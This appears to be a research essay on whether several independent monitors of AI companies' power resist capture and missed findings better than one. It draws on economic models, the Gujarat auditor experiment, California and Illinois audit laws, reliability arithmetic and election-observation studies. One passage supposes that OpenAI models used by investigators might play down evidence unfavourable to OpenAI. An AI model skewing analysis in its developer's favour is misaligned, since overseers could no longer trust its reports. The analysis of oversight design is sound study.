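The government rewards the firm if no accident happens, and takes the reward away if a monitor proves that the firm was careless. A monitor may inspect the firm before any accident. After an accident, a monitor may investigate if nobody inspected earlier or if the inspection was inconclusive. The firm can use hidden money to bribe either monitor.

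Hiriart and colleagues assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pay, perhaps because they are easier to detect. Suppose the difficulty rises with the square of the amount. One bribe of 10 then has a difficulty of 100, while two bribes of 5 have a combined difficulty of 50. If one monitor works both before and after accidents, the firm can spread the bribe over more situations, which reduces the difficulty. If separate monitors do the two jobs, the first has to worry that the second will uncover both the carelessness and the bribe. The firm can then pay the first monitor only in situations where no later investigation could expose the payment. Fitting the same bribe into fewer situations makes the deal less attractive and capture cheaper to prevent.

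Separate monitors make capture cheaper to prevent, so the government in the model investigates accidents more often and makes more use of the first monitor. The result doesn't require either monitor to be honest by nature, which makes it more useful than a result that depends on adding an incorruptible one, since nobody can guarantee that a new body will be incorruptible.

Hiriart and colleagues illustrate the idea with Canadian aviation. For many years the Department of Transport set the safety rules, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and also investigated accidents. After concern grew about the department's independence from the industry, the government moved accident investigation to a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The American Department of Energy instead combined enforcement work from two offices in a single new one. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that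 this was wise, but they do not measure how much corruption either change prevented or caused.

The model is harder to apply to AI power concentration, because there may be no accident to trigger the second investigation. A company can gradually gain control over a government's suppliers without any single event that would prompt an inquiry. By the time it openly abuses that control, an investigation may be too late. A second monitor could instead reopen the first one's files after a fixed number of years, or whenever a whistleblower came forward. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face did follow an incident, but OpenAI had invited it, so it wasn't the kind of scrutiny that would worry a corrupt first monitor.

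Hiriart and colleagues note that other economists have reached different conclusions about splitting public bodies. Kofman and Lawarée found that competing agencies can be useful if they receive related evidence, because their reports can be checked against each other. Of all these results, this one comes closest to describing redundant monitors. If two monitors both estimate a company's computing power and one reports half as much as the other, people will ask why. A monitor that takes a bribe to report a low figure therefore runs a greater risk of being caught when another is measuring the same thing.

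Shleifer and Vishny, by contrast, found that a firm controlled by several officials can pay too many bribes, because each official sets a price without regard to the others. Several corrupt monitors could similarly each threaten a company with a damaging report, though a monitor has less power to extort than an official who can refuse a permit. Monitors would then raise false alarms about companies that refused to pay, and more monitors would mean more threats. Hiriart and colleagues object that Shleifer and Vishny take the amount at stake as given and do not consider how the government might redesign the system to limit this competition for bribes.

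### Lobbying, and agencies that are already honest

Most attempts to influence a monitor will probably be legal. *The regulation of interdependent markets*, by Fiocco and Scarpa, considers firms that lobby their regulators and, like AI developers, sell products that can replace one another. When one regulator oversees all the markets, each firm's lobbying harms the others. Giving each market its own regulator removes this effect and reduces lobbying, but the regulators then fail to coordinate. The better choice depends on whether reducing lobbying matters more than coordination. A monitor doesn't set prices or grant permits, so companies would have less to lobby for, but they might still care a great deal about how it defines a market or calculates a company's share.

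Cihon and colleagues describe lobbying risks in both designs. A single body may be cheaper to influence because lobbyists have only one target. As an example, they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But when there are many bodies, powerful actors are better able than small ones to send representatives to every meeting.

Having several monitors makes lobbying them all more expensive, but the companies that most need watching can most easily afford it. Suppose a full-time representative at each monitor costs $300,000 a year. Covering five monitors would cost $1.5 million, which a large AI company would hardly notice, while a consumer group with a budget of $400,000 could cover only one. A network therefore resists capture by money only if its monitors don't depend on whoever turns up to give them information and advice.

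The value of extra monitors also depends on the aims of the existing ones. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help the politician when the agencies' aims differ from hers, but they help less if even one agency already wants roughly what she wants.

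Extra agencies can even do harm, because each may leave the work to the others. If three monitors could all check a company's report of its computing power, and checking takes months, each may wait for another to do it. A monitor with sole responsibility could not leave the check to anyone else. Ting also finds that extra agencies can be unnecessary if whoever assigns the job can take it away from an agency altogether, presumably because the threat of losing the job makes the agency do what is wanted.

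That last result is less reassuring when the monitor is also supposed to watch the government, because a government that can close a monitor for doing bad work can also close it for embarrassing ministers. In Ting's terms, the value of a second monitor depends on who the principal is. A second monitor adds little protection against capture if the principal is an honest legislature and the first monitor already shares its aims. But if the principal is the public, it can't easily tell how closely any monitor shares its aims, or whether a monitor that is honest today will stay honest under the next government. This is a reason to have spare monitors before anyone knows they are needed.

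### Many auditors, each chosen by its client

These results are all theoretical. The best experimental evidence on how to keep monitors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have environmental audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

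The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

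The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (the fine dust and soot in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant's pollution was within the limit. The difference held even among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour, rather than that the researchers had picked more honest auditors. In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction relative to the normal variation between plants.

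Gujarat had many auditors before the experiment, but they did not provide redundancy, because each plant needed a report from only one. Plants could choose their auditor, which allowed monitor shopping. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client to a more lenient rival, so competition favoured lenient auditors. Having more auditors to choose from could have made this worse.

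The researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so the results can't show which change mattered most. The experiment also didn't directly compare one monitor with several, although the repeat measurements did add a second monitor for some plants. It tested protection against the companies being watched, not against the government. Whoever controls the central pool can also abuse it by sending friendly auditors to favoured firms or refusing to pay auditors who report unwelcome results.

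A second team can also measure pollution again to check the first result. It could similarly recount the chips in a data centre or compare two copies of a company's access records. An auditor's judgement that one company had gained undue influence over a ministry would be much harder to check, so paying auditors for accuracy would work for only some of the things a monitor of AI power might track.

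### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI companies

American states have begun to create a market for AI auditors. California passed two laws in September 2026, and Illinois passed one earlier that year. These laws cover safety and compliance rather than concentrated power, but they show how much control legislators are willing to take from the companies being audited. The table compares the three laws with the two systems in Gujarat.

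| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's trial system | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, every year for large frontier developers |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Whoever commissions the audit | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The audited company may pay | The developer |
| How does pay work? | The plant and auditor agree a fee | Fixed fee, with extra pay for accuracy in the second year | Market rates, with no link to the result | No link to the result |

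California's SB 813 lets a state agency recognise auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It must consider whether an auditor is operationally independent of the company it assesses, and it must write procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. Each recognised organisation must report each year any funding changes that could affect its independence.

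The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, so a company that expects a bad report can choose not to. It can also look for a recognised auditor that it expects to be lenient, because the law does not assign auditors to companies.

Earlier versions of the bill would have made the choice of auditor even more valuable to developers. The first version that dealt with AI would have let developers use a model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or damage. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case. This reduces the reward for finding a lenient auditor, though a favourable report might still impress a jury or an investor.

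The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who assess compliance with state law to register. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2029 to open a public register, and from that date nobody may sell such audits without registering. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. These protections are useful, but a lenient auditor and a satisfied client have no reason to complain about each other. In Gujarat, the second team repeated the measurements without waiting for a complaint.

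The legislature also appears to have weakened the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from working for a client within 12 months of finishing its audit, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, plus a general rule against auditing a company when a financial or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Auditors who hope to work for an AI company after auditing it may therefore still have a reason to avoid offending it.

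The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than California by requiring audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Each year an outside auditor with technical expertise in the safety of such models must check whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess the internal controls it uses to do so.

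The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee may not depend on the audit's result. California's law has a similar rule on fees. These rules stop a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report but still let it hire a different auditor the next year. In Gujarat, the hope of being hired again could keep an auditor lenient even without a bonus. There are only a handful of large AI developers, so losing one as a client could cost an auditor much of its income.

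Illinois gives auditors much better access than METR had at OpenAI. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes with redactions. The public gets much less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. If the auditor can't publish anything more, adding two more auditors would not make a finding much harder to hide. The advantage of having several monitors depends on each being able to speak without the developer's permission.

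Anthropic has proposed giving outside evaluators more freedom to publish. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the bill, quotes the company's plan for a law requiring developers to work regularly with at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and state whether the developer had removed anything important. Apart from confidential information, the developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. This would make a finding harder to hide, but the quoted passage does not provide for anyone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

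Companies could also try to influence California's system through the one agency that will write the criteria for recognising auditors, however many auditors register. The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of the system would have had a seven-member commission set standards, with two seats for AI businesses. Competing companies may stop each other from winning special treatment, but they could all benefit from criteria that leave out inconvenient questions. If the criteria don't cover who can use a company's unreleased models, every recognised auditor might overlook the same concentration of power, even if nobody bribed or threatened them.

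MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the Californian laws as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Legislators could later add the main features of the Gujarat trial by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors at random and paying a second auditor to repeat part of the work. Random assignment would need a reasonable number of qualified auditors, because if only three organisations could examine the most advanced models, a developer would know which ones to keep on good terms with.

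## How much reliability does each extra monitor add?

Even an uncorrupted monitor will miss things. Engineers deal with unreliable parts by adding spares, and in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* that governments should do the same. He opened with a flight he had taken on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft.

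Landau was arguing against administrators who wanted no two agencies to do the same job. Such a government depends on every agency succeeding. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that all have to work. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Landau answered with the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system with enough spares can be far more reliable than any of its parts.

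Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. The blog's example is the American Defense Department, which paid an average of over $400 million per rocket launch until SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, a monitor of AI power could publish a wrong figure for years if nobody else were estimating it.

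### Bendor's transit agencies

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested Landau's argument on American public transport in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985). An earlier version of the research, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, covers three regions.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate bus and rail agencies ran overlapping services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical problems and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, trouble at one did not spread to the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either service alone.

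In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both services and did better than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its managers saw their mission as finishing the rail system and neglected the buses for several years. A single official monitor of AI power could make a similar mistake by concentrating on computing power, which is fairly easy to count, and neglecting the command of military AI.

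In the third case, which was about planning, two agencies in Minneapolis-St. Paul promoted rival transit designs. Their rivalry gave the state legislature time to study the choice and led to a final design that neither agency had foreseen, but it also made the debate excessively personal.

These cases support Landau, but three regions that differ in many ways can't show how much reliability a second agency adds. Transport is also easier to judge than monitoring. If the buses stop running, passengers notice and take the train, but a monitor that misses a concentration of power issues the same report it would if there were none.

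### What independence is worth

Bendor illustrates the mathematics with a car, in a passage that fs.blog quotes. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100. With a third circuit, the chance of having no brakes drops to one in 1,000. In general, if n independent monitors each miss with probability p,

probability that all of them miss = pⁿ.

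Suppose each monitor misses 20% of real concentrations of power, and their misses are independent. The 20% is invented, because no monitor of AI power has a track record to calculate a rate from. Two monitors would together miss 4% of concentrations, and three would miss 0.8%. Out of every 100 concentrations, the second monitor would therefore catch 16 that the first missed, the third about three more, and a fourth fewer than one.

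"Independent" here means that one monitor's miss tells you nothing about whether the others missed too. A shared cause breaks this condition. Suppose that something makes all three monitors miss together 5% of the time, while each still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss about 15.8% of the time when the shared cause is absent, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20. The probability that all three miss is

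0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

That is nearly seven times the figure for independent monitors, although each monitor is as reliable as before. The table gives the chance that every monitor misses.

| Number of monitors | No shared cause | Shared cause 2% of the time | Shared cause 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
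| 4 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

With three monitors and a 5% shared cause, adding a fourth monitor only reduces joint misses from 5.4% to 5.1%. Reducing the shared cause to 2% would lower them to 2.6% with the same three monitors. Once there are two or three monitors, making them less alike can therefore improve reliability more than adding another.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, Jones (2025) makes the same point about machines. Redundancy cannot bring the total failure rate below the rate of failures with a common cause. Such failures typically make up a tenth of all failures, which corresponds to the 2% column. Adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, keeping systems physically apart, and not letting them share control or power. The one-tenth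 figure comes from engineering, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for research organisations, which read each other's work and hire from the same small pool of experts.

Monitors can also miss the same concentrations of power because some are hard to find. Suppose half of all concentrations are easy to spot, so each monitor misses only 2% of them, and half are well hidden, so each misses 38%. Each monitor misses 20% on average. But three monitors would all miss about 2.7% of concentrations, over three times as many as the formula predicts from the average, and nearly all of these would be well hidden. For AI, the hard cases probably include internal models and secret contracts, so a network that looks reliable on average could be much less reliable for the cases that matter most.

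### What AI monitors share

Monitors of AI power could have at least five causes of failure in common.

Separate monitors may use the same published dataset. If three monitors calculated companies' shares only from Epoch AI's incomplete database of large data centres, all three would leave out the same sites. Temperature records built on shared station data have a similar weakness. Monitors can also copy each other's mistakes. *Redundancy Killers*, a paper on probabilistic safety analysis, distinguishes an outside event that makes two parts fail from a failure in one part that makes the other fail. A company's decision to stop publishing information is an outside event for every monitor that relied on it. If one monitor copies another's wrong estimate, the first monitor's error causes the second's, and readers may take the matching figures as confirmation.

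Monitors may also share a funder. One decision by that funder could end several projects, and the monitors could all be reluctant to investigate the funder's friends. They may need permission from the same company to see its records, as METR did at OpenAI. If they are in the same country, a single law or court order could stop them all. If they use the same AI model to analyse their evidence, they may all miss the same things.

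The last kind of dependence already exists. METR's investigators and Cen and colleagues both relied on OpenAI models to analyse their evidence. If those models tended to play down evidence unfavourable to OpenAI, both projects could be affected, even though they were looking for different things. Neither team found such a bias in its checks.

Stanford HAI found that developers are becoming more secretive, so every monitor that relies on public information about models already has a gap in its data. This is less dangerous than a hidden bias, because the monitors know that the information is missing.

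The clearest measured example of monitors failing for a common reason comes from Gujarat. Under the old system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who missed nearly nine out of ten violations of the limit for particulate matter. The auditors worked separately, but they all depended on the plants for their income. A second auditor hired the same way would probably have missed most of the same violations.

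All the calculations above treat failures as random. Someone who wanted to silence the monitors would look for a shared weakness to exploit, so the shared-cause figures could be far too optimistic in that case.

### False alarms, and how many monitors must agree

So far, a concentration of power has counted as found if any one monitor reports it. But every extra monitor adds another chance of a false alarm. If three independent monitors each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

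A government could wait until two of the three agree. The chance of a false alarm from at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

The price is more misses, because one monitor that finds a real concentration is no longer enough. If each misses 20% of the time, at least two miss with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

The last column of the table applies these rates to 1,000 checks in which 50 concentrations of power are real.

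| When the government acts | Misses | False alarms | Result of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor reports a concentration | 20% | 5% | 40 found, 48 false alarms |
| Any one of three does | 0.8% | 14.3% | 50 found, 135 false alarms |
| At least two of three do | 10.4% | 0.7% | 45 found, 7 false alarms |
| All three do | 48.8% | 0.01% | 26 found, no false alarms |

If a government acts on any single report, almost three quarters of its actions will be mistaken, because real concentrations are rare in this example. That might be acceptable if acting means asking a company for documents, but it would be much harder to defend if it means breaking up the company. A government could open an inquiry after one report and wait for a second before doing anything drastic. If it waits for two, the network still misses fewer concentrations and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor,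 but it misses 13 times as many concentrations as it would if the government acted on one.

When at least two of the three monitors must agree, the 5% shared cause raises misses only from 10.4% to about 11.4%, because most misses under this rule happen when two monitors fail for unrelated reasons. Shared errors increase false alarms more. If a misleading document fools all three monitors 2% of the time, and each still raises false alarms 5% of the time overall, at least two raise a false alarm together about 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent. Agreement between monitors is therefore weak evidence if they all read the same document.

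### Monitors that rely on one another

The formula pⁿ also assumes that each monitor works just as hard when there are others. As Ting's model suggested, monitors may instead leave the work to each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005), a short working paper, shows how this can cancel the benefit of extra monitors.

In Cheng's model, n people independently check a system for an error. Applied to monitors, the error would be a real concentration of power. It exists with probability π₀, and each monitor misses it with probability φ. If they all miss it, each suffers a penalty B. Lowering φ takes effort, which costs c(φ). Each monitor chooses its own φ to make the following sum as small as possible:

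π₀ × (all the monitors' miss probabilities multiplied together) × B + c(φ).

The best choice is the point at which a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it saves. When all the monitors are alike, this means

π₀Bφⁿ⁻¹ = −c′(φ),

where −c′(φ) is the extra cost of reducing φ slightly. With more monitors, an error is more likely to be caught by someone else, so each monitor's effort saves less and each lets its own miss rate rise. Multiplying both sides by φ and dividing by π₀B gives the probability that all of them miss:

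φⁿ = −φc′(φ) ÷ (π₀B).

Whether extra monitors help depends on how the right-hand side changes as φ rises, which depends on the cost of effort. Cheng doesn't work through particular cost functions, but two simple ones show how much the answer can vary.

Suppose first that c(φ) = −k ln φ, with k constant. Halving the miss rate then always costs the same, whether from 40% to 20% or from 20% to 10%. Since −c′(φ) = k/φ, the right-hand side is k/(π₀B), which contains neither φ nor n, so adding monitors doesn't change the chance that all of them miss. If k/(π₀B) = 0.1, one monitor misses 10% of the time. With three monitors, each reduces its effort until it misses about 46% of the time, and the chance that all three miss is still 10%.

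Now suppose that c(φ) = k(1/φ − 1), so that each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Since −c′(φ) = k/φ², the condition becomes

φⁿ⁺¹ = k/(π₀B).

With k/(π₀B) again at 0.1, one monitor misses with probability 0.32. With three, each works less hard and misses with probability 0.56, and all three miss together with probability 0.18. If each had kept working as hard as the single monitor, the probability that all three miss would have been 0.03. Adding monitors still lowers the joint miss rate in this case, but even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.1.

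Cheng's general result is that extra monitors reduce joint misses only when the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring is greater than one, meaning that each further halving of the miss rate costs more than the last. If each halving costs less than the last, extra monitors make joint misses more common, because a single monitor could have been extremely careful at low cost.

AI monitoring may meet this condition. Finding the largest data centres takes little effort, while finding the last few hidden ones could take years, so several moderately careful monitors might do better than one very careful monitor. But nobody has measured how much effort monitoring AI takes at different levels of care, and Cheng offers no data from any field.

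The model also leaves out individual credit, which is a strong reason to work hard. Its monitors care only about whether they fail collectively, while a research group that discovers a secret arrangement gets most of the credit. Publishing each monitor's record separately would strengthen that incentive. Funders could also ask two groups to investigate the same question without telling either about the other, though keeping that secret would be difficult in a field where most people know each other.

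### When another monitor makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less safe. He had three objections to redundancy.

His first was common-mode error, in which an extra part can introduce a fault that disables all the others. Extra engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but they raise the chance that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Each extra guard at a nuclear site might be working for terrorists. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic systems all failed when an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held their lines.

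A monitor that leaks might be the nearest equivalent of a treacherous guard. Suppose several monitors can read a company's confidential records, and each has a 3% chance of leaking something that leads the company to shut all of them out. If they lose access, they miss everything. Otherwise, each independently misses 20% of concentrations of power. The chance that no monitor finds a given concentration is then 22.4% with one monitor, 9.7% with two and 9.5% with three, but rises to 11.6% with four. This problem doesn't affect monitors that use only public information, and a law compelling access would make it harder for the company to shut everyone out.

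Sagan's second objection was shirking, the effect that Cheng's model describes. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that each reviewer relied on the others. That is plausible, but the crash alone can't show that fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

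The third was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman's example is drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A government with five monitors might feel safe giving a company an exclusive contract, assuming that one of them would raise the alarm if the company abused it.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests these objections with a computer simulation in which administrators keep hiring guards until they feel a site is secure. An earlier conference version starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Without any of Sagan's effects, hiring closes the gap. With infiltrators, security improves at first and then falls, because the managers can properly supervise only ten guards. The administrators then hire even more guards, which makes infiltration easier still.

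Shirking alone made the system wasteful but did not make it backfire. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards become 70% as effective when there are 20% too many, so 12 guards at a site that needs 10 do the work of 8.4. But effectiveness never drops below 55%, so administrators can eventually make up the loss by hiring more guards. Shirking did worsen the infiltration problem. Overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself either, but it led administrators to take on risky facilities until the system was vulnerable to infiltrators.

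Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking. Because the simulation uses assumed numbers instead of data from real sites, it shows that the effects Sagan describes are possible, but not how common they are. In the simulation, security reached the desired level when the managers' ability to supervise grew along with the number of guards. The equivalent for AI would be to expand staff vetting and secure facilities before giving more monitors access to confidential records.

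Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but disputes how much theory can show. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so reinforcements could make each of them more likely to fight. One traitor may be disastrous in a force of five but make little difference in a force of 20. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. Monitors could adopt the same rule for opening a company's most sensitive files, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

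Bunn also shows that Sagan's results depend heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to make the others shirk. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the chance that all of them fail drops from 25% with one guard to about 8% with five, then rises slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it is below 1% with five guards. Bunn considers the multiplicative version more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers presumably don't think the guards are useless.

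No public data could settle which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. People independent of the guard force would design the exercises. One difficulty is that guards know when they are being tested, so they are less likely to shirk. Bunn also argued that a guard force's effectiveness means little unless one specifies the attack, since guards who could defeat three attackers might lose to ten.

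Researchers could test AI monitors in much the same way. They could build realistic sets of company filings, contracts and access records, hide a concentration of power of a known size in some of them, and give all the sets to several monitors without saying which contain one. Repeating this with different sizes and hiding places would show how often each monitor misses a concentration, how often they all miss the same one, and how many false alarms they raise. If the monitors believed that others were checking some of the same sets, the researchers could also measure shirking.

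## What happens when monitors reach different findings?

Two monitors working separately will sometimes publish different findings about the same company. Ministers and judges then have to decide which to believe, and the company can quote whichever it prefers. Monitoring of AI power is too new for anyone to know how often this would happen or who would gain. International election observation has a longer record, and several organisations often judge the same election within days of each other.

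At the end of the Cold War, governments came under growing pressure to let foreigners observe their elections, but they refused to give the United Nations a dominant role. Many organisations took up the work instead, with equal authority. Kelley (2009) argues in *The More the Merrier?* that political opposition is less likely to block action altogether when several organisations are available. If the organisations agree, they add legitimacy to each other and to the standards they apply. But Kelley also argues that organisations with different biases, abilities and standards sometimes contradict each other or work at cross-purposes.

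When monitors agree, their findings can add to the pressure on a government. All three international missions condemned Peru's 2000 presidential election as flawed, according to Daxecker and Schneider in *Election Monitoring*. Widespread protests followed, and President Fujimori eventually resigned and fled to Japan, though a bribery scandal later that year also weakened him.

Monitors disagreed about Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election. Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reports that the Commonwealth Secretariat and a South African electoral institute were highly critical, while the West African regional body ECOWAS praised the election. The Southern African Development Community (SADC), another regional body, took a position in between.

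### Protest after a split verdict

In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) tested whether such contradictions help governments that hold flawed elections. They studied 328 observed elections held between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. They used news reports to record whether each mission approved of the election, gave a mixed verdict or condemned it. They counted a disagreement only when at least one mission approved and at least one condemned. This happened in 44% of the elections that at least one mission condemned.

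They then counted protests, clashes and similar events between the third and the thirtieth day after each election. For an otherwise average election with two missions, their model predicts about 12 such events if both missions condemn it, but only about two if one condemns it and the other approves. Their estimates imply that condemnation multiplies the expected number of events by about six, and that approval from another mission then cuts it by about 90%. A disputed condemnation is therefore followed by no more unrest than if no mission had condemned the election.

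Governments that can find friendly observers may also be better at preventing protests, which would exaggerate the effect. Morrison and colleagues controlled for the quality of the election, earlier unrest and the type of regime. In a further check, they also controlled for censorship and repression. When they compared elections only with others in the same country, the reduction was still about 80%. However, they measured election quality by experts' ratings, which may not capture every difference between elections with a split verdict and those that every observer condemned.

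An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers can randomly choose who hears about a disagreement. In December 2022, Morrison and colleagues recruited 583 people in Turkey through Facebook ads and asked them to imagine a presidential election ten years later. One candidate had won by 1% of the vote, and the loser alleged fraud. Some participants read that two observer missions had found serious problems. The rest read that one mission had found serious problems and the other had judged the election free and fair.

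Participants who read about a disagreement were more likely to think the election had been fair and less likely to support protests. They also seemed less willing to excuse threats and vandalism, but those differences were too uncertain to rely on. Only 14% of the participants supported the governing party, so the results mostly describe opposition supporters. The participants were also giving opinions about an imaginary election, which may not reliably predict what people would do after a real one.

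Both studies compare a split verdict with unanimous condemnation, which is the best result a network of monitors can produce when an election is fraudulent. Neither compares two monitors with one. If the government could have only one monitor, it might choose the one that would have approved the election, and the public would hear no criticism. A second monitor that contradicts the first does harm if the first report was sound, but helps if the first monitor wrongly found no problem.

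Conflicting findings could also affect AI policy differently from elections. A report that one company controls most of the world's computing power would probably draw fewer protesters than a report that an election was stolen. Its main readers would be officials, legislators and judges. They have more time than protesters to find out why two monitors disagree, but they may also have stronger reasons to pretend that the question is unresolved.

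### How governments choose their observers

A government that expects criticism from some observers can also invite a more lenient one. Kazakhstan's 2004 parliamentary elections had observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Council of Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of post-Soviet countries. The first two criticised the elections, while the CIS found only minor shortcomings. The electoral commission quoted the CIS at length on its website, along with the more favourable parts of the other two reports. The president's party kept its victory, and no popular protests followed.

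This is monitor shopping, which Gujarat's old system also allowed by letting plants choose their auditors. Daxecker and Schneider looked for it in 1,638 rounds of elections between 1980 and 2004, of which 388 had international observers. They classified an observer organisation as high-quality if it had been willing to criticise fraudulent elections. Three of the four organisations that failed this test, including the CIS and SADC, had never criticised a problematic election. The fourth, the African Union, had criticised fewer than 15% of highly fraudulent ones.

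| Observers present | Election rounds |
|---|---|
| One lenient organisation | 36 |
| Both lenient and strict organisations | 62 |
| One strict organisation | 139 |
| Two or more strict organisations | 151 |

Governments were about 6 percentage points more likely to have a mixture of lenient and strict observers if their country's previous election had been unacceptable, a large increase given that fewer than 4% of all rounds had such a mixture. Dependence on foreign aid also made a mixture more likely, presumably because donors wanted credible observers and the government wanted some protection from them. A fraudulent previous election did not clearly affect the chance of having only strict observers.

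Daxecker and Schneider describe inviting a lenient observer as a gamble. The observer helps the government if it contradicts the strict ones, but if they all find fraud, the case against the government is much stronger. The choice of observer can also raise suspicion, because people may reasonably suspect that a government with nothing to hide would not need a lenient one.

The evidence that the gamble reduces unrest is weaker in this study. When two or more strict organisations observed a fraudulent election, protests were clearly more likely. The estimate for a mixture of observers was too uncertain to show an increase, and Daxecker and Schneider take this as a sign that such governments escaped punishment. But the estimate for a single strict organisation was nearly identical and also uncertain, so the data do not show that adding a lenient observer to a strict one prevents protests. Daxecker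 and Schneider acknowledge that this part of their results was weaker than they had expected. Morrison and colleagues found a much clearer effect, perhaps because they recorded what observers concluded in each election instead of classifying observers by reputation.

The strategy does not always depend on well-known organisations. A few Western missions observed Azerbaijan's elections in 1998 and 2000, and more than 20 groups of many kinds did so in 2013. The United Nations and the European Union refused to observe Cambodia's 2018 election after the government stopped the main opposition party from competing. The government instead hosted members of European right-wing populist parties and presented them to the press as "EU observers".

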